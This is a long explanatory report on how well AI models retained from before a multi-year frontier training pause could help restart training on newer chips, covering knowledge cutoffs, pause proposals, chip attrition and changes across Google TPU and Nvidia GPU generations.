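# Knowledge Cutoffs and Hardware Change: How Useful Old AI Models Would Be After a Training Pause

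## What a retained model knows and how that knowledge can go out of date

A large language model learns from text and code that its developers gathered up to a certain date, and it learns nothing more once training ends. This is a minor problem while companies release new models every few months. It would matter much more during a training pause, an agreed or imposed halt to training new frontier AI models, because nobody would be training a replacement.

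Suppose such a pause starts in 2027 and lasts six years. The older models still exist as files, and people go on using them. If the pause does not restrict chip companies, they release several generations of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) in that time, each with new software. In 2033 a team sets out to train a frontier model again, with permission or in breach of the agreement. It has a building full of chips from 2032 and a retained model, which was trained before the pause on data that ends in 2026. The team asks this model to write the code that will train a successor on the new chips. How much of that code would work, and how quickly could the model learn what its training data did not cover?

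If old models turn out to be very useful here, they will make both permitted and forbidden restarts easier. They will also shorten the breakout time, which is how long a capable team needs to get from what a pause permits to what it is meant to prevent.

### Why use does not update a model

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Running the model does not change them. If an engineer explains a new chip to a model, the model may use the explanation well in that conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless someone includes it again.

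According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of providers also leave the weights behind an existing model name unchanged and release any update under a new name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. The weights are also likely to survive. Anthropic has committed to keeping those of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and describes this as a small and cheap step.

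Engineers can train an existing model further on newer text. Developers rarely do this to large models because, according to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), it is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material damages knowledge or abilities that the model already had. A pause might also forbid it.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Most developers publish one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, collected cutoffs ranging from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. It found no stated date for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

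A single cutoff date may not fully describe how recent a model's knowledge is. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data (from the later stage that shapes how a model responds) up to May 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is either the same or earlier. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only to January 2025.

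Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure this gap in *Dated Data*. They define a model's *effective cutoff* for a particular resource as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and calculated the probability each model assigned to each version's text. The effective cutoff is the month whose text received the highest probability. For models trained on the Pile dataset, it was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For the RedPajamas models, it was around 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

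Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes in the data. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several stale versions of an article can outweigh the one fresh version. The models in that study are small and old, so the dates it found are a poor guide to current models, but the mechanism does not depend on size. Tutorials and code for an old version of a programming library pile up on the web in the same way.

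Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the events happened. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates of abrupt drops | Questions refused after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
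| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |

Grok-4's results are consistent with its stated cutoff, but Claude Sonnet 4's average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023, almost two years before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the model was first trained on data up to early 2023 and that less data was added for later periods, though they cannot confirm this from outside the company. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events even when the training data covered them. Part of the decline is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any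 cutoff have the fewest pages about them.

A model's own answer about its cutoff can be wrong. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also reports that models can have knowledge from up to a few months after a stated cutoff. Models may also fail to recall information that was certainly in their training data. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are real, a Qwen model with training data up to June 2025 was still among the models with near-ceiling error rates on recent papers.

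These measurements concern news, encyclopedia articles and citations, and engineering knowledge may become sparser at a different rate. Still, a new chip comes with a manual, but bug reports, forum answers and worked examples accumulate over the following years. A retained model would therefore probably know least about the generation of hardware released just before the pause. After six years, its knowledge of the subject the team cares about could be seven or more years out of date.

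### The layers of a training system

Training a frontier model is one long calculation spread over thousands of chips, and the knowledge needed to run it comes in layers. The top layer is the mathematical method for training. It includes instructions that don't refer to any chip, such as starting with small adjustments to the weights and gradually enlarging them over the first few thousand steps to keep the run stable.

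Engineers write the recipe in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch, where one line of Python can stand for a whole layer of a neural network. They use the framework through its API, the set of named functions it offers to other programs. A compiler then turns those lines into operations for the chip and rearranges them. For example, it may merge a multiplication with the addition that follows it, so that the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

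Each resulting operation, such as a matrix multiplication, runs on an accelerator as a small program called a kernel. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), notes that the speed and cost of a whole system often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of the hardware. A kernel's programmer has to decide, among other things, how large a block of the matrix to load into the chip's fast memory at once. The best choice depends on how much fast memory the chip has, which is one reason a good kernel for one generation of GPUs may be a poor one for the next.

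Below the kernel is the instruction set, the list of elementary commands that the chip's circuits can execute. On an accelerator, one such command might multiply two small blocks of numbers at a stroke. (Engineers call everything between the model's code and the chip, from framework and compiler to libraries and driver, the software stack.)

The remaining layers concern many chips at once. The interconnect is the links and switches that carry data between accelerators working on one job. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the text and computes corrections to the weights, and the chips have to combine their corrections over the interconnect before the next step can begin. Cluster operation means keeping the whole installation running. If a chip fails, a person or program has to take the faulty machine out and resume the job from the last saved copy of the weights.

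A retained model could easily give good advice about the training method and bad advice about the instruction set. A single figure for how out of date the model is would hide this difference.

### Wrong, missing, or no longer useful

A model's knowledge can become wrong when the developers of a framework rename a function or change its arguments, because the model still writes the old form. In *LibEvoBench*, a test of how well models keep versions of Python libraries apart, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) call output *anachronistic* if it would be correct for another version of the same library.

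Knowledge can also be missing. Yu and colleagues date cuTile, a language for writing kernels, to December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose data ended in July 2025, can have learned little or nothing about programming in it. Likewise, a retained model writing code for a chip from 2032 would know little or nothing about any instructions the chip's designers added after 2026.

Other knowledge stays true but stops being useful. A model may have learned the best block size for matrix multiplication on a certain chip from 2025. That fact will still be correct in 2033, when the last of those chips has been scrapped, but nobody will need it. Much of what an expert kernel programmer knows is like this, and it goes out of date even if no software changes.

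The distinction matters because some of these failures are easier to notice than others. When the model lacks knowledge, it often invents something, and the compiler rejects it. A renamed function also produces an error if its developers have removed the old name. But developers often keep old names working so that other people's programs don't break. Cipollone and colleagues point out that the model then falls back on the familiar function, the code runs, and nothing prompts anyone to look up the new one. Obsolete tuning produces no error message. The program returns the right numbers, but perhaps at half the speed the chip could reach, which is a serious failure on a job that occupies thousands of chips for months. The team will notice only if it times the program and has some idea how long it should take.

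### Recall and adaptation

The discussion so far has covered recall, which is what a model can produce unaided. The team in 2033 would also give its model the manuals, let it run its code, and check the results. Adaptation is what a model can learn to do from material it receives after its original training, and there are a few established methods for it.

Retrieval and execution feedback both give a model new information without changing its weights. With retrieval, software finds relevant documents and places them in the model's input. Yu and colleagues describe this as a remedy for programming interfaces and instruction sets that a model has forgotten or makes up. Among the systems they cover, KernelEvolve draws on a store of knowledge about different accelerators, and QiMeng-TensorOp has the model condense low-level hardware documentation into its own prompt. With execution feedback,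 software returns compiler errors, test results and timings to the model so that it can correct its code. CUDA-LLM does this and also puts the target GPU's specifications, such as its cache size, into the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a comparatively small set of data. AscendKernelGen used it to specialise a model in writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. For a team in 2033, fine-tuning has two drawbacks that a manual does not. Someone must first produce good examples for the new chip, and a strict pause might not allow fine-tuning because it is a form of training.

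A test of recall does not measure how well a model can adapt. LibEvoBench, for instance, gives models a single attempt with no tools, so a low score shows that a model does not have the right function in its weights, but not whether it could have succeeded with the documentation. In the same benchmark, providing relevant documentation raised accuracy, while providing only a version number did not. Likewise, success with tools does not show how much a model can recall. If an agent, a model run in a loop with tools, produces a fast kernel after a hundred rounds of compiling and timing, its success may depend heavily on the compiler and the manual, and might not carry over to a chip whose maker keeps the manual confidential.

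A model's recall still affects how well it adapts. Cipollone and colleagues defend testing without tools by arguing that even an agent writes hundreds of function calls per file in a single pass and consults the documentation only where it recognises a gap. This is a fair point about how agents tend to work now, but it applies less to a team that knows its model is six years old. Such a team can instruct the agent to check every call against the current manual and can reject any kernel that misses a target speed. Cipollone and colleagues leave tests of complete agents to future work.

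*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment with language models that had almost nothing relevant to recall, because they were trained on English text from before 1931 and had never read about computers. The researchers gave them HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, with a few sample programs in the input and a hundred tries per exercise. The models solved some of the exercises, but every correct solution was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the samples. In the example the researchers show, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by swapping a plus sign for a minus. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, including code, did far better. The pre-1931 models improved slowly with size, but the largest has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

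The experiment suggests that examples in the input are of limited help when a model has no background to connect them to. A model retained from 2026 would have plenty of background, since it would have read about many generations of chips and dozens of programming languages. It would need to catch up on several years of change in a field it knows, and the talkie results don't show how easy that would be.

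### What evidence there is

Frontier training has never paused for several years, so nobody has been able to test a model at the end of such a pause. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious substitute either, which is to give a several-year-old model today's chips and manuals and have it set up a large training run.

The existing evidence is indirect. Pause proposals indicate which hardware could change, and past chip generations suggest how much. Controlled tests on new software versions and rare programming languages can separate recall from adaptation, though on tasks much smaller than a training run. Agents that write code for accelerators with little public documentation are doing something closer to the actual job. Comparisons with people matter because the engineers of 2033 would also be new to the hardware. Histories of large training runs that companies moved to new chips and networks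 give some idea of how much of the work lies outside the kernels, in parts of the system where an error may appear only when thousands of machines run together.

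## How different pause proposals would change the hardware

A retained model's knowledge of chips goes out of date only if the chips change, and whether they change depends partly on the terms of the pause. An agreement that limits only training would let chip companies release new designs. Other proposals would also restrict the design or production of accelerators, and under some of these, a team at the end of the pause would have much the same chips as at the start.

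In this example, a pause lasts from January 2027 to January 2032, and chip companies release one new generation a year unless something stops them.

| What the pause stops | New generations of training-capable chips by January 2032 | Chips available for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training only | Five | Mostly chips designed or released during the pause |
| Frontier training and all production of AI chips | None | Whatever still works from 2026 and earlier |
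| Frontier training and production of training-capable chips, with inference-only chips made instead | None | Any old chips still in service, and later whatever training chips the factories make after the restart |

### If only training stops

The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make AI companies use all their computing power for inference (running existing models) for outside customers. This rule would not limit the number or quality of chips, and the group expects inference to keep getting more efficient. The group intends the rule as a stopgap for the United States, but a longer pause could also use it.

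*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. Ten doublings over five years would be roughly a thousandfold increase. Part of such growth would come from more chips and part from better ones, and only the better ones would make a retained model's knowledge outdated.

Gan mainly examines how much warning each country would have if the other broke the agreement. In the worked example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that has stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have more computing power by then. Gan's equations make research speed depend on model capability and computing power, but include no penalty for models whose training data doesn't cover the chips they are working with. If retained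 models work less well with new hardware, catching up would take longer than Gan calculates, at least until someone has adapted the software.

The assumption of one generation a year is rough. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) covers five generations of Google's training systems, from TPU v2, deployed in 2017, to Ironwood, announced in 2025. (The count leaves out Trillium, which Google aimed at inference.) That is about one generation every two years, so a five-year pause would bring two or three. Meta seems to be moving much faster with its own accelerators, judging by the title of a company post, "Four MTIA chips in two years", cited in *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on hardware for running large models. But four chips are not necessarily four generations for a programmer, since a company can release a variant that runs the same code. Five generations is a reasonable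 middle figure for a five-year pause, and how much each one changes probably matters more than the exact count.

New chips also take time to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the judgement that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new accelerators take even longer to displace older ones. The data centres of January 2032 would therefore contain a mix of chip generations. A team with a choice could pick older chips that its model's training data covers better, but the run would be slower and the electricity bill larger.

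### If better designs stop

A pause can let factories keep making existing types of chips but not new ones. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would be likely to cause human extinction, comes close to this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt that could last for decades.

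Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them, but the treaty's executive council could cap yearly output at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest expansion.

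The treaty's article on research matters more for a retained model. It restricts work on "more performant or more efficient AI chips" and on better ways to make them. Scher and colleagues worry that efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity. The treaty's technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest, so a little design work might continue. But a factory in 2031 could well be making chips to a design from 2026. Although the chips would be newly made, the model's training data may include a great deal about their design.

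Some parts of the system would probably still change, because inspectors need ways to check how people use the chips. The draft calls for tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms on the chips, and Scher and colleagues think good ones would take two to five years to develop. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the links between chips, since training needs much faster links than inference does. A retained model's training data would not cover these additions. They might cause more problems in the interconnect than in the kernels, unless the authorities removed them before a permitted restart.

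### If production stops altogether

Scher and colleagues also considered ending chip production and destroying existing chips. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breach. They decided against this option because they think monitoring can work, and because the world would lose the benefits of running existing models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, treats a halt to hardware production as a last resort, but a feasible one because so few companies supply the necessary memory, packaging and lithography machines. The post *we need a hardware moratorium now* recommends a halt outright, arguing that governments should control the hardware because nobody can recall model weights once they leak.

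Stopping new production would be easier than dealing with chips that companies have already bought. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed. An agreement could therefore end production and still leave a large stock of old accelerators.

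It is unclear how much of that stock would still work five years later. Scher and colleagues say that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years", but they give no failure rates and mention the figure only to explain why selling a country chips is less worrying than selling it the machines to make them. The figure also applies to a world with a steady supply of better chips, where the owner of a data centre may replace a working accelerator because a new one does more with the same electricity. If production stopped, owners would no longer have that reason to replace their chips and would probably run them until they broke. Chips that inspectors had ordered switched off would probably last even longer.

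A calculation with assumed loss rates gives some idea of the range:

| Assumed loss per year | Share still working after five years | Chips needed in January 2027 to have 100,000 in January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 129,000 |
| 10% | 59% | 169,000 |
| 20% | 33% | 305,000 |
| 30% | 17% | 595,000 |

The last column uses 100,000 chips because William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than that many over four to six months. Even if 30% failed each year, an owner who began with 600,000 chips could attempt a run of about that size at the end. With half as many chips, the run would take about twice as long, assuming each chip worked as efficiently.

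The table doesn't account for failure rates that may rise with age, or for the switches, cables and power supplies a cluster also needs, which a ban on AI chips might or might not cover. Spare parts could also be a problem. Scher and colleagues would forbid salvaging components from retired AI chips without permission, and the stock would run down faster if a production stop included the same rule.

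If enough chips did survive, the knowledge cutoff would matter very little. The team could run the software that worked on those chips in 2026, perhaps including code from an actual frontier run, and the retained model would have learned from text written when engineers used those chips and that software every day. The model would know less about the last generation of chips before the pause, but by 2032 people would have used that generation for five years, and the team could give the model what they had written about it.

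The model might give better answers about frontier training than most of the people working with it, because nobody would have done any for five years and many of the engineers who used to do it would have changed jobs or forgotten the details. The harder problems would come from old machines that break down often and clusters that mix several kinds of chip.

A team that wanted new chips might have to wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that chip factories need specialised know-how, which is hard to replicate, to get enough working chips from their production lines. Some of this know-how would survive because similar factories would still be making chips for phones, but skills specific to AI chips could fade. The first restart after a long stop would therefore probably use the old stock of chips.

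### If inference-only chips take over

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and Fithian, describe the plan in Mint. Governments would stop production of chips that can train AI models, and factories would instead make chips that can run approved models but cannot practically train new frontier ones. Once there were enough new chips, governments would phase out the old ones. The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

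The plan works because training needs operations that inference does not. A chip answers a question by passing data forward through the network. To train a model, it must also work backwards from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjust the weights. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference.

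A more extreme version fixes one model's weights in the silicon. A startup called Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the company claims about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for a single user, but nobody had independently tested this at the time. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than a frontier model, so the HC1 doesn't show that the approach would work for the models people would most want to run. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that companies have had little reason to build model-specific chips because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would give companies more reason to build them.

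In the 2027 to 2032 example, the hardware change might still be incomplete when the pause ended. Companies would first have to design inference-only chips and produce them in large numbers, and Fithian accepts that governments would need a separate plan for existing chips in the meantime. If large-scale production began in 2029, many data centres could still have training-capable chips from 2026 three years later. A restart would then be much like one after a production stop, using old chips that are well covered in the retained model's training data. Holliday discusses a pause of about ten years, by the end of which most of the old chips could be gone.

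A team restarting after that would need factories to make training chips again. The team could return to a design from before the pause if someone had kept the plans and factories could still follow them, and the retained model's training data would already cover that design. But companies would have spent years improving the memory and packaging of inference chips, and they would probably want to use those improvements in a new design.

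Almost no one would be familiar with a training chip designed at the restart. No engineer would have used it, and there would be no forum posts about its faults, so a model's knowledge cutoff would put it at much less of a disadvantage relative to people. Their performance would depend more on how quickly each could learn from the same manual and failed tests. The chip's designers would know it best, and they might well use retained models while writing its compiler and first kernels.

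### Which models would remain

All the proposals so far would let people keep using at least some existing models. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people running models whose developers have already released the weights publicly. The hardwired pause would allow approved models, and the inference rule from AI Futures Project would require companies to keep serving their models.

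A proposal from September 2026 is stricter. It sets the limits of a pause by breakout time, which is how long it would take to build a gravely dangerous AI system starting from what the pause permits. It borrows this approach from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years because such estimates are very uncertain, and the margin is meant to ensure that the true figure is at least one year.

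This proposal suggests destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, tentatively including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because these models help researchers build better ones. That would override Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its released models. The proposal also treats models and chips as partly interchangeable, so a pause that allows only weaker models could allow more chips for the same breakout time.

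Destroying the best weights would leave the world with less capable models, but their knowledge would not necessarily be older. By the proposal's estimate, public weights trail the strongest private models by six to eight months in capability, and a weaker model can have just as recent a cutoff. The number of chips an authority can permit also depends on how well the remaining models can use them. If the authority wrongly assumed that a retained model would be unable to use new hardware, it would permit too many chips and have less time to respond than it expected.

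The starting date matters too. AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, would pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. A model from 2035 would presumably be much better at learning an unfamiliar chip than one from 2026.

### Whether anyone could update them

The MIRI draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training, including fine-tuning, of models made before the agreement. Below those limits, only runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the treaty, has the same limits but treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the authority has asked for more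 time.

These limits would leave plenty of room for teaching a model about a new chip. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a retained model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and a team has gathered 100 million tokens (hundreds of books' worth) of manuals, code and forum posts about the chip. Training on all of it once would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1% of what the draft allows without permission. At the speeds Scher and colleagues give, sixteen H100s could do that much arithmetic in about an hour, although a large model might need more chips to fit in memory.

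Training by trial and error would use more of the allowance, because the model has to write many kernels and learn from the ones that run fast. The draft would probably still not stop a determined effort to update a retained model's knowledge of one chip. It would also let developers train new models below the cap if they had approval and used established methods. In 2031 someone could train a modest model on current documents and use it alongside a stronger one from 2026.

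Other proposals would restrict fine-tuning more tightly. A company that had to use all its computing power to serve outside customers would have none left for fine-tuning its own models. In a hardwired pause, the chips themselves would hinder fine-tuning, because it uses the same backward calculation as other training. The HC1 is a partial exception. AI Central reports that the chip has memory for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. But someone would have to train the adapter on a different chip, and regulators would have to decide whether the result still counted as the approved model.

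Retrieval and execution feedback avoid all these obstacles, because they need only inference and ordinary computers to compile the code. A team could use both throughout the pause unless an agreement restricted what people could ask a model to do.

### Who learns during the pause

If only training stops, engineers will spend the five-year pause getting existing models to run well on each new generation of chips. They and the chip companies will produce manuals, public code and bug reports, which a retained model can read. Engineers will also learn things by practice that they never write down, so anyone restarting training would still benefit from hiring some of them.

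Some of their work would carry over to training. Both training and inference depend on fast matrix multiplication, and large models already need several chips to answer a question. But engineers who only ran models would have no reason to write kernels for the backward calculation, or to make thousands of chips exchange corrections to the weights. They would know little about how to do this on the new chips, and public code would include little of it.

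The MIRI draft would allow some practice runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. A lab could therefore run a thousand of them for about 12 days, or 100,000 for less than three hours. This would be enough to test whether the training code works, but it would reveal little about faults that appear only after weeks on a very large cluster.

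The usefulness of anything written during the pause also depends on who can see it. The MIRI draft would forbid people to publish or teach banned research, which could include work on better chips. A team with permission to restart could ask the manufacturer for confidential manuals and give them to its model. A team restarting in breach of the agreement would depend more on public documents and its own staff.

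A long hardwired pause could give engineers less practice than any of the alternatives. AI Central reports that Taalas has only one engineer working on software, part-time, because a chip that runs a single model needs so little software. If chips like this replaced programmable accelerators, far fewer people would write kernels, and there would be less new code for a retained model to read. Mint does allow for "scientific preserves" during a hardwired pause, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work under international supervision. Those sites might employ most of the people who still knew how to train a large model, and any code they published would be especially useful to a retained model.

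## What changes and what stays the same between chip generations

If chip companies keep releasing new designs during a pause, a retained model will lose more of its usefulness the more each design differs from the last. Google and Nvidia have described several generations of their training chips in detail. Google has changed very little about how its chips are organised. Nvidia has twice replaced the instructions that its fastest code depends on, though plenty of older and slower code still runs.

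### Google's TPUs

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Norman Jouppi and three colleagues at Google, covers the five generations of training chips from TPU v2 to Ironwood. Over eight years, a chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose about fiftyfold, yet the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes Ironwood. Each chip has two large cores, each with a unit that fetches instructions, a unit that works on long rows of numbers, and one or more units that multiply matrices. Software moves data explicitly between a large main memory and a small fast one.

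The compiler, XLA, has been the one constant in the software. Google's engineers first wrote their models in the TensorFlow framework and now use JAX, with a language called Pallas for kernels that need finer control. An AI model whose training data covered only TensorFlow would write code in the wrong framework today, but its descriptions of what XLA does, such as merging operations, would still be correct. Jouppi and colleagues don't attribute the change of framework to the chips, so frameworks can presumably change during a pause even if the hardware doesn't.

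Google made no attempt to keep compiled programs working from one TPU generation to the next. Each TPU instruction is a wide bundle that controls several parts of the chip at once, and Google widens the bundle as it adds hardware. Ironwood's instructions are more than 50% wider than TPU v2's. Jouppi and colleagues call backward binary compatibility "superfluous", presumably because engineers can recompile their programs. Someone who writes in JAX would hardly notice the change, but an old model that wrote machine code for a newer TPU from memory would get it wrong.

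Many sizes changed too. The matrix unit handled blocks of 128 by 128 numbers until Ironwood, which handles blocks of 256 by 256. The fast memory grew from 32 to 128 mebibytes with TPU v5p in 2023. A pod, the group of chips that Google's own links join into one machine, grew from 256 chips to 9,216. The layout of those links changed with TPU v4 in 2021, from a flat grid with its opposite edges joined to a three-dimensional grid with its opposite faces joined. A method of dividing a model that works well for 256 chips in a flat grid may therefore work poorly for thousands in three dimensions.

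TPU v4 also introduced optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to connect blocks of 64 chips in any combination. A job that needed 128 chips previously had to wait for 128 adjacent chips to be idle. With the switches, the scheduler could use any two free blocks, so it no longer needed the rule, essential in 2018, that all of a job's chips be adjacent.

The design continued to work well after a large change in what people ran on it. Google deployed TPU v2 in 2017, before the publication of the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers made up 21% of Google's production workload 15 months after their publication and 74% in 2026. The hardware suited them because, like earlier networks, they consist largely of matrix multiplications.

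These claims call for some caution because all four authors work for Google and their paper ends with a list of the TPU's strengths. They claim that engineers can easily reuse optimisations from earlier TPUs, but don't measure how much code their colleagues had to change. They also attribute some of this ease to having the chip and software teams in one company. Google can tune its models before a new TPU comes out, whereas outsiders can't start until its release. A team restarting in breach of an agreement would be in the same position as other outsiders.

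A retained model would have only an outsider's knowledge too, because it learns mostly from what companies publish. TPU v2 contained an extra type of core, the SparseCore, which Google did not disclose until a paper on TPU v4 in 2023. A model trained on every document public in 2022 would have had no information about the SparseCore, even though TPU v2 was already five years old.

### Operations per byte

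An accelerator has to fetch numbers from main memory before it can calculate with them. If a program does too little arithmetic on each byte, the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives. The break-even point is the chip's peak operations per second divided by the bytes its memory can deliver per second. TPU v2 could do 46 trillion operations and fetch 700 billion bytes per second, which gives about 66 operations per byte. Ironwood can do 2,307 trillion and fetch 7,300 billion, which gives about 316.

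For example, suppose a chip applies one layer's weights to a group of tokens. Each weight is two bytes, and each token uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Each token therefore adds one operation per byte, so a group of 128 tokens gives 128 operations per byte, ignoring the time spent moving the tokens' own data. A programmer in 2017 could reasonably have chosen groups of 128, since TPU v2 needs only 66 operations per byte.

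| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Operations per byte to break even | Highest possible share of peak speed with 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 66 | 100% |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 137 | 94% |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 229 | 56% |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 166 | 77% |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 316 | 41% |

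The choice from 2017 would limit Ironwood to 41% of its peak speed. This example is closer to inference than training, which usually processes much larger groups. But a kernel programmer can do the same calculation for any operation.

The break-even point fell from 229 on TPU v4 to 166 on TPU v5p. A model that knew only the first three generations and continued the trend would have guessed well above 229. It would have got 166 by dividing one figure in the specifications by another, a method that still worked after the tuned number went out of date.

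The method also works for another company's chips, as long as the model accounts for the width of the numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia's Rubin GPU can do 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training and fetch 22 trillion bytes per second, or about 1,590 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so each token adds four operations per byte instead of one, and a group of about 400 tokens is enough. Without this correction, the model's estimate would be four times too high.

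### Which Nvidia code runs on the next chip

Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, the company's own platform. Nvidia's last four generations of data-centre GPUs are Ampere (2020), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). Nvidia gives each type of GPU a version number called its compute capability: 8.0 for the first Ampere chips, 9.0 for Hopper, 10.0 for the first Blackwell chips and 10.7 for Rubin.

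A CUDA program can contain a binary with instructions for a particular type of chip, a more general code called PTX, or both. Nvidia's driver translates PTX into instructions for whatever GPU the program is running on. According to a May 2025 Nvidia post, a binary works only on chips whose compute capability has the same major number (the part before the point) and the same or a higher minor number, while ordinary PTX works on its own generation and every later one.

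The post demonstrates this with a small program that prints a greeting from the GPU. When the program included PTX for compute capability 5.2, which belongs to the 2014 Maxwell design, the greeting printed on a GPU with compute capability 8.9. When Nvidia's engineers included only a binary for 7.5, the greeting did not print. The program still finished without reporting an error, because they had left out error checks to keep the example short. A retained model could produce the same silent failure if it chose the wrong build settings and left out the checks.

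Hopper introduced an important exception, a set of features that Nvidia guarantees only on that exact chip. Most of them are for the Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices. Code that uses these features, even as PTX, will not run on any later generation. For Blackwell, Nvidia added a middle option called family-specific code, which also runs on later chips with the same major number. Rubin, numbered 10.7, would normally belong to Blackwell's family, but Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities* mentions a few exceptions, so anyone moving a kernel between the two would have to check that it still runs.

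### The matrix instructions

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in training, so these exceptions affect the code that matters most. On Ampere, a group of 32 threads (parallel strands of a program) issues a matrix instruction together and keeps the numbers in its ordinary registers. Hopper added instructions called WGMMA, for groups of 128 threads. Blackwell replaced WGMMA with a family of instructions called tcgen05. According to *TCGen05*, an independent analysis of Nvidia's assembler, programs for tcgen05 pass descriptions of the data to the Tensor Cores, which have their own new memory. The cheaper consumer Blackwell chips lack tcgen05.

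To convert a fast Hopper kernel to Blackwell, a programmer has to restructure the matrix code, not just rename functions. Blackwell stores the results of matrix multiplication in a different memory, and the programmer has to rework which threads issue instructions and when the others wait. A model whose training data covered Hopper but not Blackwell would understand the purpose of every step, but it would write the matrix part of the kernel for hardware that Blackwell doesn't have.

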